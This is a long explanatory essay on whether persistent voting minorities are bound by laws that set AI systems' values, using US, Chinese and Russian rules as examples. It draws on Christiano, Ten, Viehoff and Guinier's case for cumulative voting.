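# Persistent minorities and laws on the values of AI systems

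## What is a persistent minority, and what values are governments setting for AI?

A persistent minority is a group of significant size that never or almost never gets its way in voting, because the same people are on the same side in vote after vote. Political philosophers have argued for decades over whether such a group still has a duty to obey the majority's laws. That question now applies to a new kind of law. Since 2023, officials in China, the United States and Russia have issued rules on the values that artificial intelligence (AI) systems should express. An AI value law is a binding public rule on what AI systems should value, say, refuse or present as true on contested moral or political questions.

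Losing a vote is ordinary in a democracy, but when people vote in fixed blocs, the smaller bloc can lose every time. Suppose a town holds twenty majority votes a year, each between two options. If every resident is equally likely to favour either option on each question, independently of their neighbours and their own past votes, each resident has at least an even chance of being on the winning side each time. The chance that a given resident loses all twenty votes is then below one in a million. If the town instead splits into two opposing blocs of 60 and 40 percent, and everyone votes with their bloc, the 40 percent are certain to lose all twenty votes under the same rule.

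One well-known argument for majority rule applies only to the town without blocs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* explains that, under the Rae-Taylor theorem, majority rule gives each person the best expected result if each is equally likely to prefer either option. This condition doesn't hold for people in the 40 percent bloc, who already know they will probably be outvoted.

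### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a persistent minority more strictly, as one that always loses. Its standard example is Indigenous peoples within developed societies. The looser definition, a group that almost never wins, fits real politics better because even an isolated group wins an occasional vote.

Majority tyranny occurs when a majority uses its votes to violate a minority's rights, for instance by closing its places of worship. A group can suffer this once but win most other votes, or it can lose persistently without ever having its rights violated. Philosophers are most interested in the latter kind of group, called a pure persistent minority. The majority respects its rights and tries to treat it well, but always by the majority's own judgment. For example, a parliament might fund a religious minority's schools generously but choose the curriculum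 it sincerely believes is best for the children. Similarly, a majority might require chatbots to speak respectfully of the minority's faith but decide by itself which words are respectful, leaving the minority no say in how chatbots describe its religion to its own children.

Authority is a government's power to place people under a duty to obey its decisions. If a town council with authority lowers the speed limit, a driver who thinks the new limit is foolish still has a duty to keep to it, even on an empty road with no police. Legitimacy is a government's right to make and enforce decisions, including against people who disagree. In the same example, it is the council's right to set the limit and fine the driver for breaking it. A government usually has both or neither, but on some views it can have one without the other. For example, a state might have the right to collect a war tax from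 a pacifist who, for reasons of conscience, has no duty to pay it. So a group that says an AI value law does not bind it may mean that its members have no duty to obey the law, or it may be making the stronger claim that the state has no right to enforce the law against them.

A persistent minority in the full sense loses on many issues, not just AI. One example is a religious community that has lost on schooling, marriage and dress, and then loses on AI too. It has no victories to set against its defeats and no votes to trade. People who want chatbots to discuss assisted dying frankly, in a country whose parliament keeps voting to make chatbots refuse, have both, because they win and lose like anyone else on taxes, schools and housing. The distinction is blurry, however, because a single AI rule can cover many subjects. A rule about the moral outlook of a general-purpose chatbot determines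 how it talks to everyone about abortion, history, religion and the family. People who lose that one vote may have lost on a dozen questions that they would otherwise have fought separately.

### How a law reaches a model's values

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns from a vast amount of text. Its developers then train it further by rewarding some answers over others. For a lawmaker's purposes, its "values" are the resulting pattern in what it recommends, refuses and treats as true. Governments can influence that pattern in several ways.

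Governments can act as customers by telling their agencies to buy only models that meet certain terms. Companies remain free to sell other models elsewhere, but a company that finds it costly to maintain two versions may give everybody the one the government wants.

Governments can also make a licence, a status or market access depend on a test. Examiners ask the model questions and compare its answers with the ones they expect. The people who write the questions therefore decide much of what the law requires in practice.

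Under a duty on output, by contrast, the provider is responsible for the model's output to the public and chooses how to comply. It can change the training data, filter the finished text, or list subjects for the model to refuse. Refusals rarely get a company into trouble, so a cautious provider has reason to make its model refuse more than the law requires.

The remaining route is through the documents in which companies state their models' values, such as Anthropic's Claude's Constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) describes how developers use such texts to choose training data and fine-tuning examples, and to decide which behaviour to reward. An edit to the document therefore affects what later models learn. McMullan and Frazier expect this route to attract politicians both because of that effect and because the documents are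 in plain English. A legislator's aide could mark one up without asking an engineer, and the legislator could show the amendment to voters. Company employees currently write most of these texts, with some outside consultation. No electorate has voted on them, and they are not AI value laws.

### The United States: rules for a customer

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order, which is a presidential directive to the federal administration that needs no vote in Congress. It allows agency heads to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that models not "manipulate responses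 in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

The order is a value law even though it demands neutrality. It names one political camp's doctrine as its example of dogma. Americans disagree bitterly about whether that doctrine is dogma, so the order takes a side on a contested question, whichever side is right.

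The order is narrower than its title suggests, because it governs only federal purchasing and leaves room for exceptions in national security systems. Trump wrote that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the breach within a reasonable period can lose the contract and must then pay the cost of removing the model. But vendors can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosure, for example by showing the agency the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message), so a company might well comply with an opinionated model if it describes the model candidly.

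The president's budget office supplied the details in guidance published on 11 December 2025 and signed by its director, Russell Vought, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to rewrite their procurement policies and set up a way for staff to report answers that violate the principles. It lapses after two years unless the director decides otherwise. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, agencies should also identify which transparency terms are material to payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. In May 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements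 on to its contracting officers, including those who buy for the agency in charge of nuclear weapons.

The US government works through purchasing rather than legislating for every model partly because the First Amendment protects speech from the government. McMullan and Frazier consider a hypothetical statute that would force companies to write a ban on "wokeness" into their value documents. They conclude that it would run into trouble almost immediately, because American courts presume that a law aimed at the content of speech is unconstitutional. The government has much more freedom when it declines to buy a product, and it can also require plain factual disclosures and regulate conduct. The First Amendment therefore limits an American majority's power to set AI values directly by law, apart from any concern about persistent minorities.

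Legislatures have still been active. McMullan and Frazier mention a bill in Congress modelled on Trump's order and an Iowa bill that passed the state's lower house. They also list existing laws in Illinois, Colorado and New York City on AI discrimination in employment decisions. The Illinois law, an amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, is the clearest case of a statute from an elected legislature. The governor signed it in August 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. It bars employers from using AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and it requires them to tell workers when they use it.

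It is debatable whether this law sets values for AI. It governs what employers do with a system's output and does not restrict what chatbots say about race or sex. But it defines discrimination by effects rather than intentions, which is one side's view of what discrimination is, and any developer who sells hiring software in Illinois has to build that view in.

### China: a duty on what the public reads

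China sets values for AI mainly through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the state's internet regulator, published a draft for comment in April 2023 and issued the final text with six other government bodies that July. The measures took effect on 15 August. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to uphold the "core socialist values", twelve values the Communist Party adopted in 2012, including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. It also bans a range of content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system.

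Several words on the list would appeal to almost anyone. The Party decides what they officially mean, and regulators have built them into compliance procedures. Providers whose services can shape public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. A technical standard of February 2024 listed violations of core socialist values first among its risks, and had developers test their models using a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally.

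### Russia: an examination in traditional values

Russia has a statute, Federal Law No. 243-FZ, that covers large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed it at third reading on 8 July 2026 (lawyers Thotahewage and Tarasenko, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, 2026). The upper house approved it on 17 July (Interfax, *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies*, 2026), and the president had signed it by 26 July (Interfax, *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026). The law creates two privileged categories: "sovereign" models, which are Russian throughout, and "national" models, which may build on foreign components with an open licence. Both must have a Russian developer, process data inside Russia and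 comply with "traditional spiritual and moral values", among other conditions (law firm sl.legal, *Russia adopted its first AI law*, 2026).

Applying for either status is voluntary, and the law does not ban other models, including foreign ones. But the government may name the cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. Antipov (2026) reported in *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки* that status would bring preference in state purchasing and access to government data, with education and public services as the first areas of use. The test could therefore affect which models Russian schools can use, even though it is formally voluntary.

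The details of the test took shape in November. On 4 November Tatar-inform's *В АП заявили о планах проверять ИИ на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) quoted Alexander Zhuravsky, an official in the presidential administration, who wanted the testing of models against traditional values written into law. The July statute had already established the principle for the two categories. CNews' *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026) reported that on 27 November the digital ministry published draft by-laws for public comment, which it had written with industry representatives.

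The exiled broadcaster TV Rain found the testing rules among the government's published drafts and described them in *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). Only the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences would examine the models, with federal funding. Applicants would have to disclose their model's architecture and give the examiners unlimited access to the model. The examiners would set test tasks and compare the answers with reference data, partly using other neural networks as graders. They would publish updated tasks at most once a year. The ministry plans for the rules to take effect on 1 March 2027.

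The scheme under discussion in August, as Antipov described it, involved several accredited laboratories and left the final decision to the ministry. Officials saw no need for a new list of values at the time, because Presidential Decree No. 809 already contained one. They had not worked out how a laboratory could measure notions such as justice and historical memory. Whoever writes the reference answers will have to work that out, and will thereby decide what the decree means for every model that wants the status. President Vladimir Putin has openly stated the purpose, warning in remarks quoted by TV Rain that a model trained on alien values imperceptibly suggests those values to people, and that Russia must therefore control the behaviour of its own models.

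### Which of these rules did a majority make?

The debate over persistent minorities is about the duties that a fair vote creates. On one influential view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher Thomas Christiano, a citizen who ignores a democratic law claims a greater say than everyone else, because everyone had an equal say in making it. Permanent defeat is a problem for this view because the losers did have equal votes. The duty to obey does not arise for people who never had an equal say, so permanent defeat cannot cancel it.

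The idea of a persistent minority therefore does not apply directly to the Chinese measures, which administrative bodies issued in a state where the Communist Party does not compete for power in elections. Russia is a less obvious case because its parliament passed the law by the ordinary steps. But the deputies had won their seats in 2021, after a court had outlawed Alexei Navalny's opposition movement as extremist and a new law had barred people involved with extremist organisations from standing. No free vote has ever shown how many Russians reject the official list of traditional values, so they may be a small minority or a large majority. Their natural complaint is that citizens had no fair say, and people who like the list can make it too.

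Illinois is at the other end. Voters freely elected the legislators who voted on the statute. A group that lost on this statute, as on everything else, could ask whether it has a duty to obey even a democratically made law.

Trump's order is harder to classify. It has some claim to a democratic mandate, because voters elected the president, Congress has given presidents wide powers over federal purchasing, and Congress could pass a statute to undo the order. Officials with delegated powers of this sort make much of the law in any modern democracy. But no majority of legislators voted for the two principles, and the people they directly bind are officials and contractors. A group arguing from permanent defeat would have to show that it also keeps losing the elections for the offices that could withdraw the order.

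The Chinese and Russian texts are still useful as hypothetical cases. A freely elected parliament could adopt either one word for word, and the people in that country who lose every vote would then have to decide whether they had a duty to obey it.

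## Why might permanent defeat release a group from a majority's laws?

The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people who lose every vote may have no duty to obey the laws that result. He reaches this conclusion from a theory meant to show that citizens must normally obey even laws they think are wrong.

### Why obey a law you think is wrong?

Christiano's theory begins with equal worth, as Mladenović (2015) explains in *Public Equality, Democracy and Justice*. Human beings can recognise what is valuable, arrange their lives around it and create more of it. Christiano holds that everyone with this capacity has the same moral status, so justice requires a society to advance everyone's interests equally. Mladenović has doubts about the argument's claim that there are no relevant differences between people, because a gifted violinist can be rich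 and famous at five. But most democrats would accept the conclusion anyway.

People disagree about what it takes to advance everyone's interests equally. They live different lives, misjudge their own interests and those of strangers, and tend to hold ideas of the common good that suit themselves. A government could in fact treat everyone equally and still leave half the country convinced that it had treated them unfairly.

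Christiano thinks something has gone wrong in that case, and he illustrates it with a debt. A debtor pays the money into the creditor's bank account on the agreed day but doesn't mention it. The creditor misses the payment and telephones to ask for the money. The debtor has done what justice required, but the creditor couldn't see it, and Christiano counts this as a defect. His principle of public equality therefore requires a society to treat people as equals in a way that each of them can see.

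An equal say in choosing policies on tax or schools can meet this standard, because anyone can check that they have the same vote as their neighbour and the same right to argue and stand for office. The policies can't meet it by themselves, because people will dispute whether they are fair. Christiano also argues that people should have an equal say when they live in a common world, a society whose members depend so heavily on the same courts, schools and public services that they all have roughly equal stakes in how it develops.

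Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, argues against giving extra votes to people with better judgment because people also disagree about whose judgment is better. Anyone who received fewer votes would have good reason to suspect that society cared less about their interests.

The duty to obey follows from this. A woman who evades a tax because she thinks it unjust claims a greater say than her neighbours and so treats them as inferiors, even if she is right about the tax.

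Public equality also limits a parliament's authority. Christiano uses it to derive liberal rights (freedom of conscience, association, expression and private life) and a guaranteed economic minimum. A parliament that knowingly violates the core of these rights can't claim to treat everyone as equals, so its decision creates no duty to obey.

### What a group loses when it never wins

On Christiano's view, a persistent minority may have all these rights and still lack something the theory requires. He says people need an equal say because unequal power would damage three of their interests.

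One interest at stake is correcting other people's bias. Everyone's judgment leans towards their own situation, so everyone needs some way to challenge the judgment of others. A group that loses every vote can complain about the majority's bias but can never get the law changed. Su (2019), in *How to Justify Democracy to the “Constant Losers”*, describes a further difficulty that Christiano raises: the majority doesn't need the group's votes, so it has no strategic reason to listen to the group or explain itself.

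People also have an interest in being at home in the world, which means living in a society whose rules and customs make sense to them. No one gets this completely, but most people can find some of their own outlook in the law. A persistent minority lives entirely under rules that other people thought sensible.

Finally, people have an interest in others recognising and affirming them as equals. A single defeat is not an insult, because somebody has to lose, but if the same group loses for thirty years and everybody can see the pattern, its members have reason to conclude that their interests count for less than other people's.

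Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, completes the argument by comparing permanent defeat with undemocratic rule. Taking away people's votes is objectionable because it damages these three interests, and permanent defeat damages them too, since the group in effect lacks the means to affect law and policy. So anyone who objects to taking away votes for this reason should also object to permanent defeat. Christiano concludes that the existence of a persistent minority violates public equality, however kind the majority is.

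The comparison is imperfect because people who keep losing votes in a free country can still publish, protest, campaign and go to court, while the subjects of a dictator often can't. Su builds an objection on this difference, arguing that having a say is not the same as getting your way. Su asks why the minority would have any claim to win if the majority listens attentively, takes great pains to explain its reasons, and remains unconvinced. This objection seems right when the majority does listen, but it is less reassuring when the majority has won for decades without listening and expects to go on winning.

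### Why the duty disappears instead of being outweighed

You may not have to do what a duty seems to require, either because something more important outweighs it or because the duty never existed. If you promise to meet a friend for lunch and then come across a badly injured stranger, you should help the stranger, but the promise still counted for something and you owe your friend an apology. If someone made you promise at gunpoint, you never had a duty to keep the promise.

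The duty to obey a democratic law can have two kinds of limit. A countervailing limit competes with the reasons to obey. If a democratic parliament votes for an unjust war, for example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a citizen may have a real duty to respect the vote and a stronger duty to oppose an attack on innocent people. An undercutting limit removes the reasons to obey. Christiano treats the defeat of a persistent minority as an undercutting limit because it violates the same principle that gave democratic decisions their authority.

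Christiano defends the distinction with the example of a legislature that forbids one innocent citizen to vote in the next election or two. Almost everyone thinks this decision should be overturned, yet if democratic decisions always carried some weight, the choice of millions ought to outweigh one person's ballot. Christiano argues that the decision had no weight because it openly denied somebody's equality.

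The difference matters to a minority deciding whether to comply. If its permanent defeat were merely countervailing, the group would have to show that each law did enough harm to justify disobedience, but if the defeat is undercutting, it doesn't have to show this, because the vote gave it no reason to obey. It may still have practical reasons to obey, such as avoiding damage to a legal system that everybody needs. Some laws, such as those against murder, also repeat duties that people have anyway, and permanent defeat doesn't remove those duties.

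### How much must a group win?

In his book, Christiano proposes a "minimum outcome standard", under which society treats a group unjustly if it fails to satisfy the group's interests above some threshold. The standard doesn't require equal success, and Su explains why with the example of a town where 90 people care most about economic efficiency and 10 care most about the environment. Equal success would give each camp half the decisions, and proportional success would give the environmentalists a tenth. A minimum standard might require only that they win 5 percent of the time, a figure Su picks for illustration.

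The modest standard suits the theory's assumptions about human ignorance. Nobody can measure exactly how well a law satisfies each person, and people revise their own wishes, but we can tell without exact measurement when a group has got nothing. Christiano adds that meeting the threshold isn't enough for public equality. A dictator could keep every group well above it while denying all of them a vote.

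In his 2011 reply, Christiano words the requirement differently, saying that every significant group must have "some minimum of input". A group can have input without ever winning a vote. For example, a parliament might consult a minority on every bill and rewrite a few clauses to meet its concerns, then pass every bill over its objection. Whether that minority has crossed the threshold depends on which wording one uses and on how much the consultation changed.

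His remedies fit either version. A persistent minority should receive partial autonomy, meaning control over some of its own affairs, or strong rights of consultation. In 2015 he also mentioned altering the way the whole society makes decisions. He accepts courts that strike down laws, but only where they reliably catch violations of public equality and leave other laws alone, and he wasn't sure that American courts pass this test. (Cindy Holder, another critic, pressed him on Indigenous peoples, whose claims may rest on conquest as much as on lost votes.)

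### Ten's objections

Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, argues that the minimum outcome standard undermines the rest of Christiano's theory. Christiano says that a fair procedure can bind people even to unjust results. But under this standard, a parliament can lose authority because one group's results are too poor, even when everybody can vote, has liberal rights and has enough to live on. If poor results matter this much, it is unclear how far a fair procedure can justify obedience.

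The standard also seems to protect the wrong people. Ten mentions migrants who face very unjust treatment, and offenders who serve excessive sentences because voters believe myths about what criminals deserve or what long prison terms achieve. These people may suffer far more than a persistent minority that the majority treats decently, yet the standard would release only the minority from the law.

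Ten's last objection is that nobody may be to blame for a persistent minority. It may exist only because religious, ethnic and economic interests happen to line up, without anyone having planned it. Each of its members still has the same vote and the same rights as any member of the majority. Ten therefore finds it implausible to call this a violation of public equality.

Christiano replied in the same journal symposium. He argues that an unjust law's authority depends on whether the injustice amounts to a public denial of equality, not on how severe it is. A democracy can make laws that are seriously unjust and still binding, which leaves room for people to disagree about justice. The persistent minority is different because it has no effective part in making the decisions. He also denies that this makes democracy a mere tool for producing good results, because something can be valuable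 in itself but only under certain conditions. Pleasure may be an example, since many people see no value in a sadist's pleasure.

This deals fairly well with the worry about outcomes, at least if the threshold concerns input, but it leaves the uncomfortable result about prisoners. Christiano can point out that a sentence harsh enough to violate core liberal rights would lose its authority. For lesser injustices, he has to accept that a badly treated person may be bound by a law when a well-treated one is not. That sounds odd, but the duty, on his view, comes from having an equal say, and a prisoner who can vote may find allies at the next election. The argument from an equal say does not apply to migrants who cannot vote.

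Christiano gave a more useful answer about blame four years later, in reply to someone else. He pointed out that for a long time people did not understand that sexual talk in the office could intimidate and silence women. He thought that even a society devoted to equality could have made this mistake. Its members would still have violated women's equality, because the limits on what people may do to each other apply even when they act in good faith. Ten could respond that someone in the office did something, whereas a voting pattern is not something anyone did. But once people have noticed the pattern, keeping the same voting rule is a choice, and the minority can fairly complain about that choice.

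Christiano doesn't think this justifies replacing elected politicians with someone wiser. If a majority might mistreat a minority, giving power to an even smaller group is unlikely to help, and he cites evidence that robust democracies protect basic rights better than authoritarian states do. Likewise, a group that always loses in parliament gains little if parliament hands all decisions about AI systems' values to a board of engineers that the group can't vote out.

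### Viehoff's alternative

One can reject Christiano's argument for the duty to obey and still think that the duty comes from equality. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, accepts that citizens should respect each other's judgment but doesn't see why respect requires obedience. I can respect your capacity to think about justice by protecting your freedom to speak, and even by giving you a vote, without treating your mistaken opinion as a reason to do what you want. An appeal to autonomy doesn't help either, because when everyone must obey the vote, each citizen gains a tiny share of control over millions of other lives but loses a large share of control over their own.

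Viehoff starts with relationships such as friendship and marriage. A husband who makes every important decision because he has more money doesn't have an equal marriage, even if he cares about his wife's interests as much as his own. Equals have to avoid using such advantages to settle their disagreements. Citizens face the same problem on a larger scale, because they disagree about justice and still need common rules. Obeying a procedure in which everyone has an equal say lets them settle on rules without the stronger imposing their will, which Viehoff calls "coordination without subjection."

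He gives the example of a taxpayer who could grant herself an exemption that would actually make the tax system better. She should still pay, because exempting herself would mean using a power over the common rules that her fellow citizens probably lack.

The implications for persistent minorities are less clear. For Viehoff, it matters that nobody has more control than anyone else, not that each person has a positive influence on the result, so even a coin toss could have authority. A minority therefore has to show that other people have more control than it does. Showing that it has no effect on the law, as Christiano would, isn't enough. Individual voters have equal votes, but a comparison of blocs shows that one bloc decides everything, which looks a lot like the marriage. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that majoritarians overlook the power of numbers and so can't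 explain this inequality.

Viehoff says that authority fails if citizens vote only for their own benefit. This could release the victims of a selfish majority from its laws, but not a pure persistent minority, whose majority means well. Christiano, by contrast, designed his argument with that group in mind.

### Applying the argument to an AI value law

Suppose a freely elected parliament adopts Russia's test of traditional values and requires every chatbot offered to the public to take it. Officials appointed by the governing majority write the reference answers. A religious minority that has already lost on schooling, marriage and dress votes against the law and loses again. The law would clearly be a majority decision, so Christiano's argument can apply.

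The interest in correcting bias is most obviously at stake. The examiners' assumptions would enter chatbots' answers about history, morality or the minority's own faith, and some of the people who receive those answers will later vote. Unlike a speed limit, a rule about what chatbots present as true could affect what voters think about the rule itself. Ten describes a similar danger, without mentioning AI, in which an elected government controls how people form their beliefs between elections and so becomes unlikely to lose a free one. An AI value law that worked this way would weaken the minority's chance of ever persuading anybody. The size of the effect would depend on how much people rely on chatbots and whether they have other sources.

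Whether a group can feel at home in the world depends more on how far the law reaches. Christiano thinks that people can satisfy much of their wish for a familiar culture by forming associations with like-minded people. A religious community could do this with AI by running a model that explains its faith in its own terms. Trump's purchasing order, which no majority of legislators voted for, still allows this. The imagined statute would prohibit it if the community's model counts as offered to the public. The community may then have a complaint about freedom of conscience or association, even if it won most other votes.

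A parliament can't avoid the difficulty by ordering chatbots to be neutral. Christiano considers a dispute over stem cell research that destroys fertilised eggs, which some people regard as killing persons. He argues that living in a society that ignores your principles is just as oppressive as living in one that imposes principles you reject. To someone who thinks the research is murder, a chatbot that presents it as a matter on which opinions differ gets the most important thing wrong. Neutrality might still be the best policy, but it is also a loss for the people who voted against it.

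It is harder to judge whether the law denies anyone's standing as an equal. Christiano allows majorities to legislate on controversial moral convictions, and every such law rejects somebody's view. A statute that lists a community's doctrine among the errors chatbots must avoid certainly looks like a public judgment against the people who hold it, but its text alone does not prove that it denies them equal standing unless it also violates a basic right. Stronger evidence would be that the community has never managed to affect any law, whether on AI values or anything else.

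### Is it enough to lose only on AI?

Losing every vote on AI usually doesn't release a group from the majority's laws if the group often wins on other issues. Christiano's argument for an equal say depends on people having equal stakes in the common world as a whole, not in each law. A rule about how chatbots describe Sikhism, for example, matters more to Sikhs than to most other people. If stakes are equal only across the whole package of laws, it makes sense to count defeats across the whole package too. Suppose parliament holds a hundred votes, ten of them about AI. A group that loses all ten but wins half of the others has got its way 45 times. Its members may be furious about AI, but they still have ample influence over the law.

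Viehoff's account gives a similar answer. He imagines a couple who want to lead a Christian marriage, where one spouse is a church deacon and knows much more about what that requires. If she makes all the important decisions because she knows more, the marriage is no longer equal, unless her partner has the final word in other areas of roughly equal importance. Viehoff cares about equal control over the relationship as a whole over time, not at each moment.

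The phrase "roughly equal importance" lets a group argue that some defeats outweigh many victories. A devout community, for example, may care so much about what machines teach its children that no number of victories on roads and pensions could make up for losing on that issue. But if each group could decide how much each issue counts, any group could become a persistent minority by counting only its defeats. Public equality has to be visible to everyone, so a group would need to show that an issue matters in ways outsiders can recognise, such as its effect on the group's schools or ability to pass on its language.

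A single vote on a chatbot's outlook already covers many disputes, and if the chatbot's answers shift opinion, a group defeated on AI may also start to lose votes that have nothing to do with AI. Its losses on AI would then be an early sign of wider defeat. Christiano's threshold would still apply to the wider defeat, and the group would have to show that this defeat had happened.

### Who would be free to disobey?

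According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the existence of a persistent minority undermines a democracy's authority, at least over that minority. Ten thinks Christiano's theory suggests a broader loss of authority. When a parliament violates liberal rights, the law loses authority for everybody, because the parliament acts in the name of all citizens. Ten would expect an injustice to the poorest citizens to have the same effect on everyone, but finds Christiano unclear about this. In one passage of his book, Christiano says only that the victims needn't grant the parliament as extensive a right to rule as others must.

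For a pure persistent minority, the narrower answer is more convincing. A member of the majority who breaks the AI value law still puts her own judgment above that of people who had no more say than she did. Her neighbour's permanent defeat gives her a reason to support reform, but it doesn't obviously permit her to ignore laws she had a fair chance to influence. Christiano says democratic authority would fail altogether only if violations of basic rights were extremely severe, widespread and unavoidable.

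The narrower answer is still quite radical. Permanent defeat is a pattern across many votes, so no single statute causes it. If the pattern removes the minority's duty to obey the AI value law, it also seems to weaken the minority's duty to obey the tax code and the planning rules. A group that wants to be free of the AI law alone would need a different argument, probably one about its rights.

A minority released from a law on chatbots' values might find that little changes. Such a law mostly binds the companies that build and supply chatbots, whose owners and staff may well belong to the majority and so would still have a duty to comply. A religious school run by the minority could install an unapproved model with a clear conscience, if it could find one, but the chatbots on its pupils' phones would still give the majority's answers. Christiano's remedies of consultation and partial autonomy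 would be worth much more to such a group than permission to disobey.

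## What does a majority owe the losers, on Guinier's account?

Lani Guinier, an American law professor, thought a majority owes the losers a turn at winning, and proposed voting rules that would give them one. She had litigated voting rights cases in the 1980s for the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation. In April 1993 President Bill Clinton nominated her to head the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. He withdrew the nomination five weeks later, after critics attacked her academic articles as a plan for racial quotas. *How Radical Is Lani Guinier?* (Lewyn 1994) describes the dispute. She then published the articles as a book, *The Tyranny of the Majority*. In the title, she uses "tyranny" loosely to include a majority that monopolises power even if it violates nobody's rights.

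### Why winners usually look after losers

Most American elections give a whole district to whoever gets the most votes. In *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power*, Guinier lists the assumptions that make this seem fair. The main one is reciprocity, the idea that winners treat losers as they would like to be treated after the next election, because they know some of their supporters may defect to the losing side. Two others are that voters who lose in one district share the views of voters who win in others, and that residents of a district share enough interests for one representative to serve them all.

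A permanent majority undermines these assumptions. It doesn't fear defections, and if the same bloc wins in every district, the losers have no allies elsewhere.

Racially polarised voting, in which voters of different races consistently back different candidates, can produce such a majority. Boston Review's *The Tyranny of the Majority*, a review of Guinier's book, gives the example of a district with 20 Black voters and 80 white voters, 45 of them Democrats and 35 Republicans. The Democrats need six Black votes to win and the Republicans need sixteen, so both parties should offer Black voters something. But the Democrats won't make an offer to win six Black votes if it drives away ten white voters.

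Relatively few hostile voters can have this effect. Suppose the voters who leave switch to the other party. If the Democrats won all 20 Black votes but lost 15 white voters, they would have 50 of the 100 votes, one short of a majority. The Republicans would also have 50 if they won all the Black votes but lost five white voters. So 20 of the 80 white voters could make it pointless for either party to court the minority, even if the other 60 had no objection.

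Guinier thought majority rule was fair only when majorities shift, so that people who lose on one issue can join the winning side on another. She wrote mostly about race because the Voting Rights Act protects racial and language minorities, but Lewyn notes that she recognised majority rule may be unfair to any significant group that always loses. She also warned that such a group has little reason to take part in the system and may be tempted to overthrow it.

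### Taking turns

Under Guinier's proposal, the majority and the minority would take turns issue by issue. The majority would still win most of the time, but the minority would be sure to win sometimes. Briffault points out in *Lani Guinier and the Dilemmas of American Democracy* that this goes beyond the familiar idea that majorities may not vote away fundamental rights, because it limits the majority's power over the ordinary business of government. It therefore also helps a pure persistent minority, which the majority may treat kindly without ever giving it a turn.

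In *Tests of Political Fairness*, Guinier judges an electoral system by whether it encourages people to take part, produces genuine debate instead of polarisation, and offers real inclusion instead of only token representation. She thought the standard American remedy often failed these tests.

That remedy was to draw some districts in which Black voters formed the majority. It rested on Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress amended in 1982 to cover electoral rules with discriminatory results, whatever their purpose. Guinier litigated the leading case, *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), and the number of Black elected officials rose steeply afterwards. *Democracy and Dis-Appointment* (Karlan 1995) explains why she was still dissatisfied. Black turnout often rose for the first credible Black candidate and then fell. Some representatives in safe seats ignored their constituents, and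 putting Black and white voters in separate districts gave them no reason to form alliances. Guinier wanted something better than these districts, though she preferred them to ones drawn without regard to race.

### How cumulative voting works

Her preferred alternative was cumulative voting, in which several seats are open at once and each voter has as many votes as there are seats. Voters can spread their votes among the candidates or give them all to one.

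Suppose there are *V* voters and *s* seats, each voter has *s* votes, and a minority of *m* voters gives all its votes to one candidate, who receives *sm* votes. The other *V − m* voters have *s(V − m)* votes. They can shut out the minority's candidate only by putting *s* candidates ahead, and their best method is to spread their votes evenly, giving each candidate *V − m*. The minority is therefore certain of a seat if *sm* is greater than *V − m*, which means that *m* must be greater than *V/(s + 1)*, or more than 1/(*s* + 1) of the voters.

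With seven seats, the threshold is one eighth, or 12.5 percent. If 126 of 1,000 voters give all seven votes to one candidate, that candidate gets 882 votes. The other 874 voters can give seven candidates at most 874 votes each if they split their votes evenly, so they cannot win all seven seats. By the same reasoning, a group needs more than 2/(*s* + 1) of the votes to be sure of two seats.

Cumulative voting can produce very different results from ordinary citywide voting. Lewyn imagines a polarised city that is 59 percent white and elects six councillors. When every voter casts one vote for each seat, white voters choose all six. Under cumulative voting, the other 41 percent would be certain to elect two if they voted as a bloc.

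### The evidence from local elections

The best-known test took place in Chilton County, Alabama. In *Dillard v. Chilton County Bd. of Educ* (1988), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama approved cumulative voting for the county commission and the school board. Both bodies had admitted that their existing elections violated Section 2. Black people made up 11.86 percent of the county's population and lived throughout it. Some Black plaintiffs wanted ordinary districts instead, but their map needed a district about twice the proper size to include most Black residents.

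The settlement gave each body seven seats, so Black voters fell just short of the 12.5 percent threshold. The judge accepted this because the threshold describes a worst case that rarely occurs, in which the majority runs exactly seven candidates, divides its votes equally among them and gives none to the minority's candidate.

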